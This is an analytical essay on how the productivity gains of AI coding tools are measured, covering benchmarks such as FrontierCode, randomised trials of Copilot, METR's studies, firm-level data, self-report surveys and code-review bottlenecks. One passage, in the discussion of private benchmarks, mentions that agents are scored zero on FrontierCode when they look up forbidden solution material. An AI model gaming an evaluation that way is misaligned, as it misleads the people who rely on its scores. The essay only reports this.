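On 27 October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark meant to measure whether maintainers would merge an agent's work. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the problems from projects they maintain and worked over 40 hours on each. The instructions are deliberately incomplete, as a colleague's request would be. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should find and fix both. Terminal-Bench spells out almost everything, so it may be the better guide for a firm whose staff write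 detailed specifications.

Grading uses a list of weighted criteria, and a solution that fails any essential one gets zero. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Because the score gives partial credit, it isn't the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge. An agent that met every essential criterion and half of the others on each problem would get a respectable score without producing a perfect patch. Scores are lower than the 80% that models had reached on SWE-bench Verified because the new problems are harder and the graders are stricter, not because agents have become worse.

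The maintainers' care seems to have been necessary. In 80% of the problems, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally merged, often because reviewers found subtle mistakes in that code. In one case, an auditing agent found a security hole in the merged version. SWE-bench treated merged code and its tests as the standard of correctness, and these corrections suggest that the standard was rough.

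Cognition sells Devin, so it competes in the market it is grading. Its model SWE-2 fell from 50.0% on the previous version to 23.9% on this one, a larger drop than the leading models had, which is some evidence against favouritism. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reported 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro for an earlier version, but that is Cognition's own figure.

Cognition keeps the problems private, which makes it much harder for models to learn the answers in training. Artificial Analysis (2026) now also bases 60% of its general index of model ability on private problems or withheld answers, and it gives agents zero on FrontierCode when they look up forbidden solution material. But the faults in SWE-Bench Pro were found partly because an outsider could read its tests, which isn't possible with a private benchmark.

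Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should trust a ranking without an audit trail, in which its publishers report what their audits found, which unstated requirements the tests assume, how they checked for leaks, and how the models score on any cleaner subset. The owner of a private benchmark could meet most of these demands by letting a few independent engineers inspect the problems and publish their error rates. A buyer can apply the same standard on a smaller scale by asking the people who maintain the code how many of 20 passing patches they would merge.

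## Finding out what the tool was compared with

A tool can write code that maintainers merge and still save its users no time, because they might have written the same code just as fast without it. Any claimed gain depends on a baseline, which nobody can observe because a team can't do the same job for the first time both with and without the tool. Researchers and vendors have instead used an estimate, other people's work, or the same people's work on other tasks. In data from three companies that tried GitHub Copilot, changing the comparison raised the estimated gain from 6% to 26%.

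### Estimates of the work without the tool

In the late 1980s many companies bought CASE tools hoping for large productivity gains. Granger and Pick (1991), in *Computer-Aided Software Engineering's Impact on the Software Development Process*, looked for evidence of those gains and found very little. Reports often compared the time a project took with CASE to an estimate of how long it would have taken without it. One report gave gains at DuPont but didn't explain where they came from. The only empirical study Granger and Pick knew of had asked managers how much they thought a tool helped.

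Suppose a team finishes a project in 600 hours, and its manager thinks it would have taken 1,000 hours without the tool. The speed ratio is then 1.67. If the project would really have taken 700 hours, the ratio is 1.17, and if it would have taken 1,400, the ratio is 2.33. An honest estimate can easily be too low, because software projects often overrun, and a low estimate understates the gain. A manager who chose the tool and makes the estimate afterwards has a reason to estimate too high. A company can check its estimator's accuracy by having the same person estimate a few projects that don't use the tool and comparing those estimates with the actual hours.

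Granger and Pick ran an experiment with a comparison group. Eleven student teams at the University of Cincinnati wrote the same program, which tidied the layout of Pascal code. Seven teams worked without a CASE tool in spring 1989. Four designed their programs that autumn with Excelerator, then the most widely used CASE product. The CASE teams' programs scored between 44% and 75% for completeness. Of the other seven programs, three scored about a third, and four crashed and scored nothing.

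Excelerator was not assigned at random, so any other difference between the two terms could have affected the result. For instance, the instructor had already taught the project once by autumn. Granger and Pick thought this mattered little, and the two classes had similar grades and work experience.

Their figures for time are harder to accept. The CASE teams coded about five times as fast according to the students' own logs, but only about 1.3 times as fast according to the computer's records of how long they were logged on. Only the smaller difference was statistically significant. The logs and the computer's records may not cover exactly the same work, but a gap this large between the two measures suggests that some students kept poor logs.

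### The Copilot trial of 2022

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, most of them from India and Pakistan. They randomly gave 45 of them Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. The other 50 could search the web as usual. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript, which only had to read a request as text and return the right reply. Programmers were timed until their program first passed 12 tests, which they could see. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, with more for faster work.

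Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without, a saving of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, which corresponds to working 1.3 to 9 times as fast. The trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this job, but how much it helped is very uncertain.

The job also suited the tool. METR's researchers later objected that writing a basic web server is unlike most software work, and that the code for one probably resembles much of the code that language models learn from. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied collaboration on large projects or the quality of the code. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

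A later randomised trial at Google found a smaller effect. Developers with AI were about 21% faster on an enterprise task (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*).

### Field experiments at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined data from three experiments in which developers did their normal jobs. Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. Accenture offered it to about three fifths of 320 developers in July 2023. A large electronics manufacturer, which the paper doesn't name, invited 3,054 developers in random order that autumn. The combined analysis covered 4,867 people and found that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week.

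That figure applies only to people who took up the offer. At Microsoft, just 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks, and it took two reminders the following February to raise the share to 42.5%. Comparing everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who wasn't would therefore have diluted the effect. Cui and colleagues corrected for this with a method that, in its simplest form, is a division:

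effect on users = difference between the groups ÷ difference in their take-up

If the group offered the tool completes 10% more work, and its share of users is 40 percentage points higher, the effect on users is 25% (10% divided by 0.4). This assumes that the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it. A manager deciding whether to buy licences can expect a gain closer to 10%, unless a larger share of staff use the tool than in the trial.

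Even with thousands of developers, the estimates were imprecise, because most developers completed no pull requests in most weeks. The combined gain of 26% has a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. The estimate for Microsoft was 27%. Its developers had averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, so this is roughly one extra pull request every four weeks. The estimates for Accenture (18%) and the manufacturer (54%) were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues had to guess who had used Copilot in that experiment, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

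The same paper shows how much the results depend on the comparison group. Cui and colleagues used the random offers, but they also made difference-in-differences estimates, which compared developers who had started using Copilot with those who hadn't yet, regardless of why.

| Company | Gain in pull requests, using the random offers | Gain, using difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 8% |
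| Accenture | 18% | 53% |
| Manufacturer | 54% | 2% |
| Combined | 26% | 6% |

Some of these gaps are noise, and the two methods can describe slightly different groups of users. But if the experiments are right, the difference-in-differences estimate is far too low at two companies and far too high at the third, so no single correction would reconcile the methods. At Accenture, perhaps the busiest developers adopted Copilot first. A reader who has only a difference-in-differences estimate can't tell from it whether it is too high or too low.

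Microsoft ended its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for them. METR later had a much worse version of this problem.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR randomized tasks rather than developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks of up to about two hours and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

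The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The tasks on which METR allowed AI took 34% longer on average than the others, but the developers' forecasts showed that these tasks, chosen by coin toss, were slightly harder. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

METR's developers defined their tasks before the coin toss, so the result could not change just because AI led people to split their work into smaller pieces, as a count of pull requests could. Their times also included making the changes that reviewers asked for. Cui and colleagues answer this concern about pull request counts by saying that the usual size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. That assumption is reasonable for an autocomplete tool in 2022 but riskier for agents that can open pull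 requests by themselves.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it giving instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

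Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, which is a reasonable criticism of the trial. However, those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that comparisons within a group of 16 people can't settle whether experience made a difference. They also warned that newer models might speed up the same developers on the same kind of work, and the models have since improved greatly. The trial is now mainly useful as history and for what it showed about people's estimates.

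### How the results fit together

The three studies used different baselines for different work:

| Study | Work without the tool | Kind of job | Result with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Other freelancers doing the same task | A small new program | 55.8% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Colleagues without an offer of Copilot | Normal company work | 26% more pull requests a week |
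| Becker and colleagues | The same experts doing other tasks | Changes to projects they knew well | 19% more time |

A change in the baseline alone can turn a large gain into a loss. Suppose a job takes 36 minutes with AI, including the time to write instructions, wait and check the code. For a programmer who would need 80 minutes by hand, the speed ratio is 2.2. For an expert who knows exactly which ten lines to change and would need 30 minutes, it is 0.83. The AI's performance is the same in both cases. These ratios are close to the results of the Copilot trial and METR's trial, respectively.

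Some of the evidence supports this explanation. METR's developers lost more time on tasks they knew better, and less experienced developers at Microsoft gained more from Copilot. It can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also used different tools and different standards for finished work. METR's developers had to satisfy demanding reviewers, while the freelancers only had to pass 12 tests.

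The measures are also less alike than they sound. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, describes the field experiments as roughly halving the gain in the Copilot trial, from about 55% to 26%. But 55.8% less time per task means 126% more tasks an hour, so on the same scale the gain fell by about four fifths. Part of the drop is to be expected, since a weekly count also depends on meetings, reviews and other work that Copilot didn't speed up. According to the review, every later extension of the Copilot trial to a broader population also produced a smaller gain, which is a good reason not to use 55.8% as a forecast for a whole company.

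### METR's second experiment

METR began another experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

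Both intervals include zero, so neither estimate on its own rules out the possibility that AI had no effect. But for the returning developers, the data fit a 35% saving about as well as no saving. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, based partly on conversations with them, but it called its data only very weak evidence of how much. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post from April, reports that people were nevertheless citing the experiment as proof of an 18% boost to productivity.

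The experiment had run into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. This affected the estimate in several ways.

Taking part meant doing about half of one's tasks without AI, and more developers than before declined. Those who expected AI to help them most had the most to lose by joining. If their expectations were even partly right, AI helped the participants less than it would have helped those who declined, so the average gain among participants understated the gain for developers as a whole.

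Between 30% and 50% of the developers in METR's study said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, six of them take 96 minutes each and four take 40, so AI saves 26% of the time across all ten. If the developer submits only the six, even a perfectly run experiment will find a saving of 4%. METR's developers probably withheld a smaller share of their tasks, so this example illustrates the bias but doesn't estimate its size.

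METR paid $50 an hour this time instead of $150, which made people more likely to refuse or hold tasks back and so probably strengthened both biases. The lower pay also makes the refusals harder to interpret, because some people who turned down $50 might have accepted $150 with the same tools.

Some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If people abandon the long, tedious tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is, which again understates AI's advantage.

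A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If the agent needs an hour and the developer spends 40 minutes of it on something else, the first task has taken only 20 minutes of the developer's time. Recording the full hour would make the task with AI appear to take three times as much of the developer's time as it did. But a developer could also forget the short interruptions needed to answer the agent, which would make AI look faster than it was, so the direction of this error is less certain.

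A few other problems could have exaggerated the benefit. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them, and time saved on a task nobody would otherwise have done is worth less than it appears. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed, although METR doesn't report which version was usually better.

On balance, METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low. I expect the bias to be substantial for the keenest users and moderate for the rest, because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out. Many of the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects, where METR had expected AI to help more, but their estimated saving was lower than that of the returning developers. The intervals are wide enough for chance to explain the difference.

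METR listed several ways around these problems, such as running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks, which it later tried in a pilot. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop people withholding their favourite tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part.

### Comparing people with themselves

Microsoft has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, argue that a randomised trial there is no longer feasible. Taking Copilot away from some engineers would disrupt their work and push them towards other assistants. The trial would then measure the harm of losing a familiar tool instead of the benefit of having one.

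The study compared each engineer's weeks of Copilot use with the same engineer's weeks without it, using data on 16,223 engineers from February to December 2025. After controlling for time spent coding and browsing, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest use than in weeks of no use. The increase was 21% in weeks of light use and 39% in weeks of moderate use.

Comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences in skill, but a person's work also varies from week to week. Someone hunting an obscure bug may code all week, get little from Copilot and finish no pull requests, in which case the type of work explains both the low use and the low output. Heilman and colleagues ran several checks for problems like this. Using Copilot in Word and Excel, which should not affect coding, predicted almost no change in pull requests, and an engineer's use of the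 coding tool predicted a change of only 1% to 2% in colleagues' output. These checks make a general burst of activity an unlikely explanation. Heilman and colleagues also report that the result held when they tested whether easier types of task explained it, but two tasks of the same recorded type can differ greatly in difficulty.

The estimate could also be too low. If Copilot lets an engineer finish early and stop coding, holding coding time equal removes that benefit. Engineers may also have used another AI tool in some weeks counted as having no use, since the data leave out Copilot's command-line version. The 40.5% figure is plausible, but it comes from researchers with a commercial interest in it and deserves less confidence than its small standard error suggests.

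### What self-reports are worth

The most widely quoted finding from METR's first trial is that developers believed AI had cut their task time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%. Before starting, they had forecast a cut of 24%. Experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

These developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, which they also reported themselves. As in any survey of time saved, the weak point is the estimate of the time without the tool, and an error there can reverse the sign of the result. If a job took 60 minutes with AI and would have taken 50 without, someone who guesses 75 for the time without AI will report a 20% saving instead of a 20% loss.

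AI may also make work feel shorter. Some of METR's developers said that working with it took less effort, and most kept using Cursor after the trial. This makes the refusals in the second experiment harder to interpret. A developer who won't give up AI for $50 an hour clearly values it, but may value it partly for comfort.

Developers can also underestimate how much a tool helps them. In the Copilot trial, the people who had used the tool estimated a 35% gain in productivity, well below the measured one. The people who hadn't used it watched a one-minute video and estimated that it would have helped them by 35% too. Using Copilot for an hour therefore seems to have made little difference to the average estimate. Since self-reports were too low in this trial and too high in another, readers can't correct them by applying a standard discount.

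A further problem with repeated surveys is that their results can change sharply from year to year, as they did for Atlassian, a company that sells software for managing teamwork. According to Atlassian (2025), the overwhelming majority of developers in its 2024 survey had not yet seen real productivity gains from AI. In 2025, 68% reported saving more than ten hours a week. In 2026 that share fell to 25%, according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), or 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

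Coding tools did not become less capable in 2026, and 87% of that year's respondents agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster. The drop has several possible causes. About 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-written code, which may have used up some of the hours saved. Some people may have started comparing their work with the previous year's, when they already had AI, instead of with work done entirely by hand. The samples also differed. Atlassian's *State of Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025) covered 3,500 developers and managers, while the 2026 survey covered only about 1,500 people. A threshold can also magnify a small change. If many people who had guessed 11 hours in 2025 guessed 9 in 2026, the share above ten hours would fall sharply even though the average changed little.

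The 2025 figure was always hard to interpret. ITPro reported from Atlassian's research that coding took up about 16% of developers' time, or 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. If all ten hours saved came from coding, developers would have needed 16.4 hours to write the same code without AI, about 2.6 times as long. But Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) explains that the question covered all of a developer's work, so some of the savings could have come from faster searching or work on documents.

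Atlassian has a commercial interest in these results. SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026) reported that the company is basing its AI strategy on reducing the work around coding, and a finding that faster coding leaves developers short of time helps to sell products that do this. The respondents' answers may still be true, and their complaints about reviews and meetings are probably more reliable than their estimates of hours.

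Asking people to estimate their own gains doesn't produce a firm number, even when the organisation asking has no product to sell. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a survey in which respondents estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, compared with 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. If so, knowing about one experiment changed people's answers about their own work, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers estimated for themselves could also shift for reasons unrelated to how much they produce.

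## Following written code to delivered software

Speeding up coding doesn't speed up the rest of a software project. Someone still has to agree what to build, review the code, test it alongside everything else and release it. If a tool speeds up only the coding, the gain for the whole job is:

overall speed ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here *p* is coding's share of the original working time and *s* is the speed ratio for coding alone. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent on coding. Doubling the speed of coding saves 15 hours, so the feature takes 85 hours and the overall speed ratio is 1.18. If coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain and the ratio would be 1.43. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning about parallel computers in 1967.

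Most of the possible gain comes from the first increases in coding speed. In this example, coding ten times as fast gives an overall ratio of 1.37, and further increases add little. The ratio also depends heavily on *p*. Instant coding would give a ratio of 1.19 if coding takes only 16% of the time, as in Atlassian's survey, and 5 for a hobbyist who spends 80% of the time coding.

The formula holds only if the other work stays the same, and it may not. Suppose 20 of the other 70 hours are spent on review. If reviews take 75% longer because there is more code to read or less reason to trust it, the 15 extra hours cancel the entire saving. An agent that also writes the tests would instead reduce the 70 hours.

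The formula also counts hours of work and ignores waiting. A change may wait two days for a reviewer who needs twenty minutes. Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, applies a rule from factory management called Little's law, which holds for a stable system:

average time to finish = average number in progress ÷ number finished per week

A team that finishes 10 changes a week and has 20 in progress takes two weeks to finish each one. If agents raise the number in progress to 40 but the team still finishes 10 a week, each change takes four weeks.

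Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, a company that sells tools for building and testing code automatically. Its data for August 2026 cover more than 22 million automated runs. Since the first quarter, daily activity had risen 40% on feature branches, where developers keep unfinished work, but only 17% on the main branch, which holds the accepted code. Unfinished work may be piling up, though some of those branches may be experiments that an agent wrote in minutes and developers readily discarded.

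### What happened at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton looked for the missing output in companies' records. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, gave them data on about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The events included code changes on GitHub, calendar meetings, and tasks in Jira, a program for assigning work.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. They argue that the comparison is fair because adoption dates depended a good deal on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which had little to do with a firm's growth. That is plausible, although a fast-growing firm might also push for faster legal approval.

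| Measure | Effect of coding assistants | Effect of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Jira tasks and projects completed | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

A Jira task, or "issue", counts as resolved once the work is in production, so resolved issues are a much closer measure of delivered software than pull requests are. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%, so delivered software grew by much less than the 30% increase in code.

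The study doesn't rule out a useful overall gain from agents. If coding is 30% of the work and agents make it 1.23 times as fast, in line with the rise in pull requests, the formula predicts an overall gain of 6%. Most managers would welcome a gain of that size, and the study could easily have missed it.

The estimates cover whole firms, including engineers who never opened the tool, which partly explains why they are lower than those from studies of individual users.

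Chen and Stratton attribute the lost gain from agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In their model, AI affects both how much code people produce and how good it is. More code adds to reviewers' work, and so does worse code, because they have to review the same change again.

Some invented figures show how strong this effect could be. Suppose a firm's reviewers can do 100 reviews a week. Its coders submit 80 changes, and a quarter of them need a second review, which uses all 100. With agents, the coders submit 98 changes and 40% need a second review, which would take about 137 reviews. The reviewers can still do only 100, enough to finish about 71 changes, down from 80. A sensible firm would move some coders to reviewing, and its output would recover, but the extra reviewing would take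 up some of the time saved on coding.

If each Jira issue now contains a third more work, the same number of issues means a third more output. Chen and Stratton tested whether issues had grown by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each one. They found no evidence that adopting AI changed the average predicted time.

Chen and Stratton also looked at the kind of work in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, which sorted about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms. Before firms adopted assistants such as Copilot, 54% of a worker's tasks were coding jobs that needed little knowledge of the company. Afterward, this share rose by one percentage point, so engineers had evidently not moved in large numbers from coding to planning. They conclude that the tools increase demand for code, but a one-point rise is weak evidence for that.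 The analysis doesn't cover autonomous agents.

Neither test measures whether engineers now solve the same task more thoroughly. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of the research, suggested that teams may spend the time they save on extra testing, more careful reviews or cleaning up old code. It had also found that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code on average. If that code includes useful tests, the benefit may appear later as fewer faults, which a count of resolved issues would not show. Jellyfish also pointed out that many firms were using AI mainly on low-risk maintenance, and that it might be too soon to see results.

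Firms could instead have used the gain to employ fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineers. They therefore couldn't rule out a 10% cut in engineers, which would raise output per engineer by 11% if the firm still resolved the same issues.

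### From lines of code to releases

Mert Demirer said in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that developers were reporting that AI let them do a day's work in minutes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed such gains through each stage of production for more than 100,000 developers, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use.

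They matched each adopter of a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers in the same year who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Supervised agents" work alongside a developer, while "autonomous agents" work on a task separately and submit a pull request.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum, rounded |
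|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues report that commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. They added the autocomplete gains of people who adopted Copilot in 2022 to the agent gains of people who adopted agents in 2025, so the totals don't describe any single group of developers.

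The 180% is also an average of each person's percentage change, so it gives great weight to people who started with very little. Going from one commit a week to three, for example, is a 200% gain. The estimates for the most active quarter of developers add up to about 90%, which is a better guide for a company of professionals.

The release figures have a different limitation. They exclude most developers, because the researchers could not calculate a percentage change for anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. The 30% therefore does not cover people who released their first program because an agent made it possible.

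People also often adopt a tool just before a burst of work, so the burst can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two products that contain no AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed a jump that soon faded. Users of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, settled at 23% more commits. Even if timing explains all of that 23%, most of the 109% increase for supervised agents remains.

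The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a more general version of the formula at the start of this section. Each stage combines material from the previous stage with human effort. If the amount of incoming material grows by a factor *A* and the human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of:

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

The number θ measures how much the stage depends on its incoming material. With θ at 0.75, a 1% increase in material raises output by about 0.75%. The number ρ depends on how easily extra material can replace human effort. If ρ is −1, the expression becomes 1 ÷ (1 − θ + θ/A), which is the earlier formula with different letters.

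Demirer and colleagues found that the model best fits the autocomplete results with θ near 0.75 and ρ near −3, which makes the bottleneck much tighter. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code can't raise the next stage's output by more than 59%. Starting from the 228% rise in lines, the model gives increases of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. These are close to the measured results, but this is only modest support for the model because the researchers chose θ and ρ to fit those five results.

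Supervised agents raised lines of code by 741%, more than three times the increase from autocomplete. If agents only wrote lines, the same model would again predict about 9% more releases, because people would still have to do the later work. The measured gain was 20%, so agents seem to help with later stages too, such as preparing commits and pull requests. This is encouraging because it means the bottleneck is not fixed. It also suggests that a tool that writes still more code will increase releases less than one that takes over some of the work that follows.

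Demirer and colleagues then checked whether the extra software reached users. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000 to 50,000 before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But the total use of each month's new apps during their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

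The new apps may be worse, or users may have no more time to look for apps than before. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right. They conclude that the extra apps have not matched people's tastes any better, since so few found even a small audience. That conclusion is slightly too strong. If launches doubled from 40,000 a month to 80,000, the number of apps reaching ten ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200, even with the lower share. Most of the extra apps would still have received fewer than ten ratings.

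App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves, and programs like Rašić's browser that may have only one user. An internal tool that saves ten accountants an hour a day is valuable even if it is never downloaded from a store. For consumer apps, however, the evidence is fairly clear that the large increase in launches has not yet led to more use.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

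These studies estimate what happens when developers start using AI. A company that already uses it may care more about whether a better model would deliver more software. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier, and access did not return until 1 July. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated the 19 days without the model as a natural experiment, because users did not choose when they lost access.

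Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. During the suspension, about three quarters of the 297 developers' pull requests named Opus 4.8, which had scored 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with many faulty problems.

When Fable 5 was available, the share of pull requests merged within seven days in its users' projects was 1.4 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the true effect could be zero. Many users did not go back to Fable 5 when it returned, which dilutes the estimate. Hua corrected for this and estimated an effect of 2.7 points for pull requests that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

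Five ordinary model upgrades gave a similar result. Among 1,208 developers who switched to the newer model, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). In a related comparison covering six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

The merge rate was a poor measure for this purpose because it could rise by only about 7 points. Before Fable 5 came out, the projects were already merging 92.7% of these developers' pull requests within a week.

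The merges also involved little outside judgement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical wait before merging was under half an hour. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied. If Opus 4.8 needed three corrections over two hours and Fable 5 got the same job right in ten minutes, the author would probably merge the result either way, and the merge rate would be the same.

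Hua tried several measures with more room to change. Access to Fable 5 did not change the share of pull requests merged within an hour, initially about 75%. The share that failed an automated check also hardly changed after the upgrades. These results make a large improvement in quality less likely, but they don't measure working time. The weekly count of merged pull requests could reflect time saved, but Hua compared only one week with the next, and a 10% gain would fit the data.

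Hua could identify the model only when a pull request's description named it, which happened in about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code. Repeating the analysis on all pull requests by the same people gave an effect of 0.5 points, again not significant. This is some reassurance that the sample wasn't misleading, though Fable 5 had written only a small part of the larger set.

Hua favors the explanation that people mostly give agents jobs the older model can already do. This seems right for many of these developers, whose work was already going smoothly. A more capable model is more useful only if people give it harder problems. But Hua's title is too sweeping, because the study couldn't measure hours and so can't establish that no more work got done.

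Demirer and colleagues found contrary evidence. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But commits measure volume, which can rise without any change in the share that a project accepts. Opus 4.5 may also have made agents good enough for jobs that had been too hard, while Opus 4.8 already handled most of what people wanted in June 2026.

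### Whether software could do the reviewing

The developers in Hua's study mostly merged their own work, so the study can't show what happens when a colleague has to approve each change. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that the right approach to review depends on who is doing it. Someone who programs alone and has no users faces a different problem from a team maintaining decade-old software.

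*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company with a "2x mandate" and divided the time for each pull request into coding, waiting for a first human review, and getting from that review to a final decision. Among changes of similar size by the same author, AI-written ones took slightly less time to code but roughly 15% to 20% longer to get from first review to final decision. The wait for a first review accounted for little of the delay, so starting reviews sooner would not have removed most of it.

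In public GitHub projects, by contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median agent pull request was merged faster than the median human one in every month studied. One reason may be that projects merged agents' work without review more often than humans' work, although this was becoming less common. Projects that sometimes skipped review merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without it, but only 25% of their bug fixes. Maintainers seem more likely to review changes that could do more damage.

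Awan (2026) compared 669 developers in projects that had adopted agents with 228 in projects that had not. Reviews became quicker, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so faster reviews are not necessarily a response to agents.

Some of the extra time that companies spend on AI-written code may also come from distrust. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people reviewing code written by humans before October 2021, with some passages labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. The label alone made reviewers take longer, though they did not examine the code more closely. If this also happens at work, review times could fall as people get used to the tools, even if the code doesn't improve.

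Some projects have responded by limiting which contributions they accept. The open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, according to *the final bottleneck*. Scientific American reported that low-quality AI submissions have been taking up maintainers' time at some projects. Automatic closing protects that time, but it also turns away good work from strangers.

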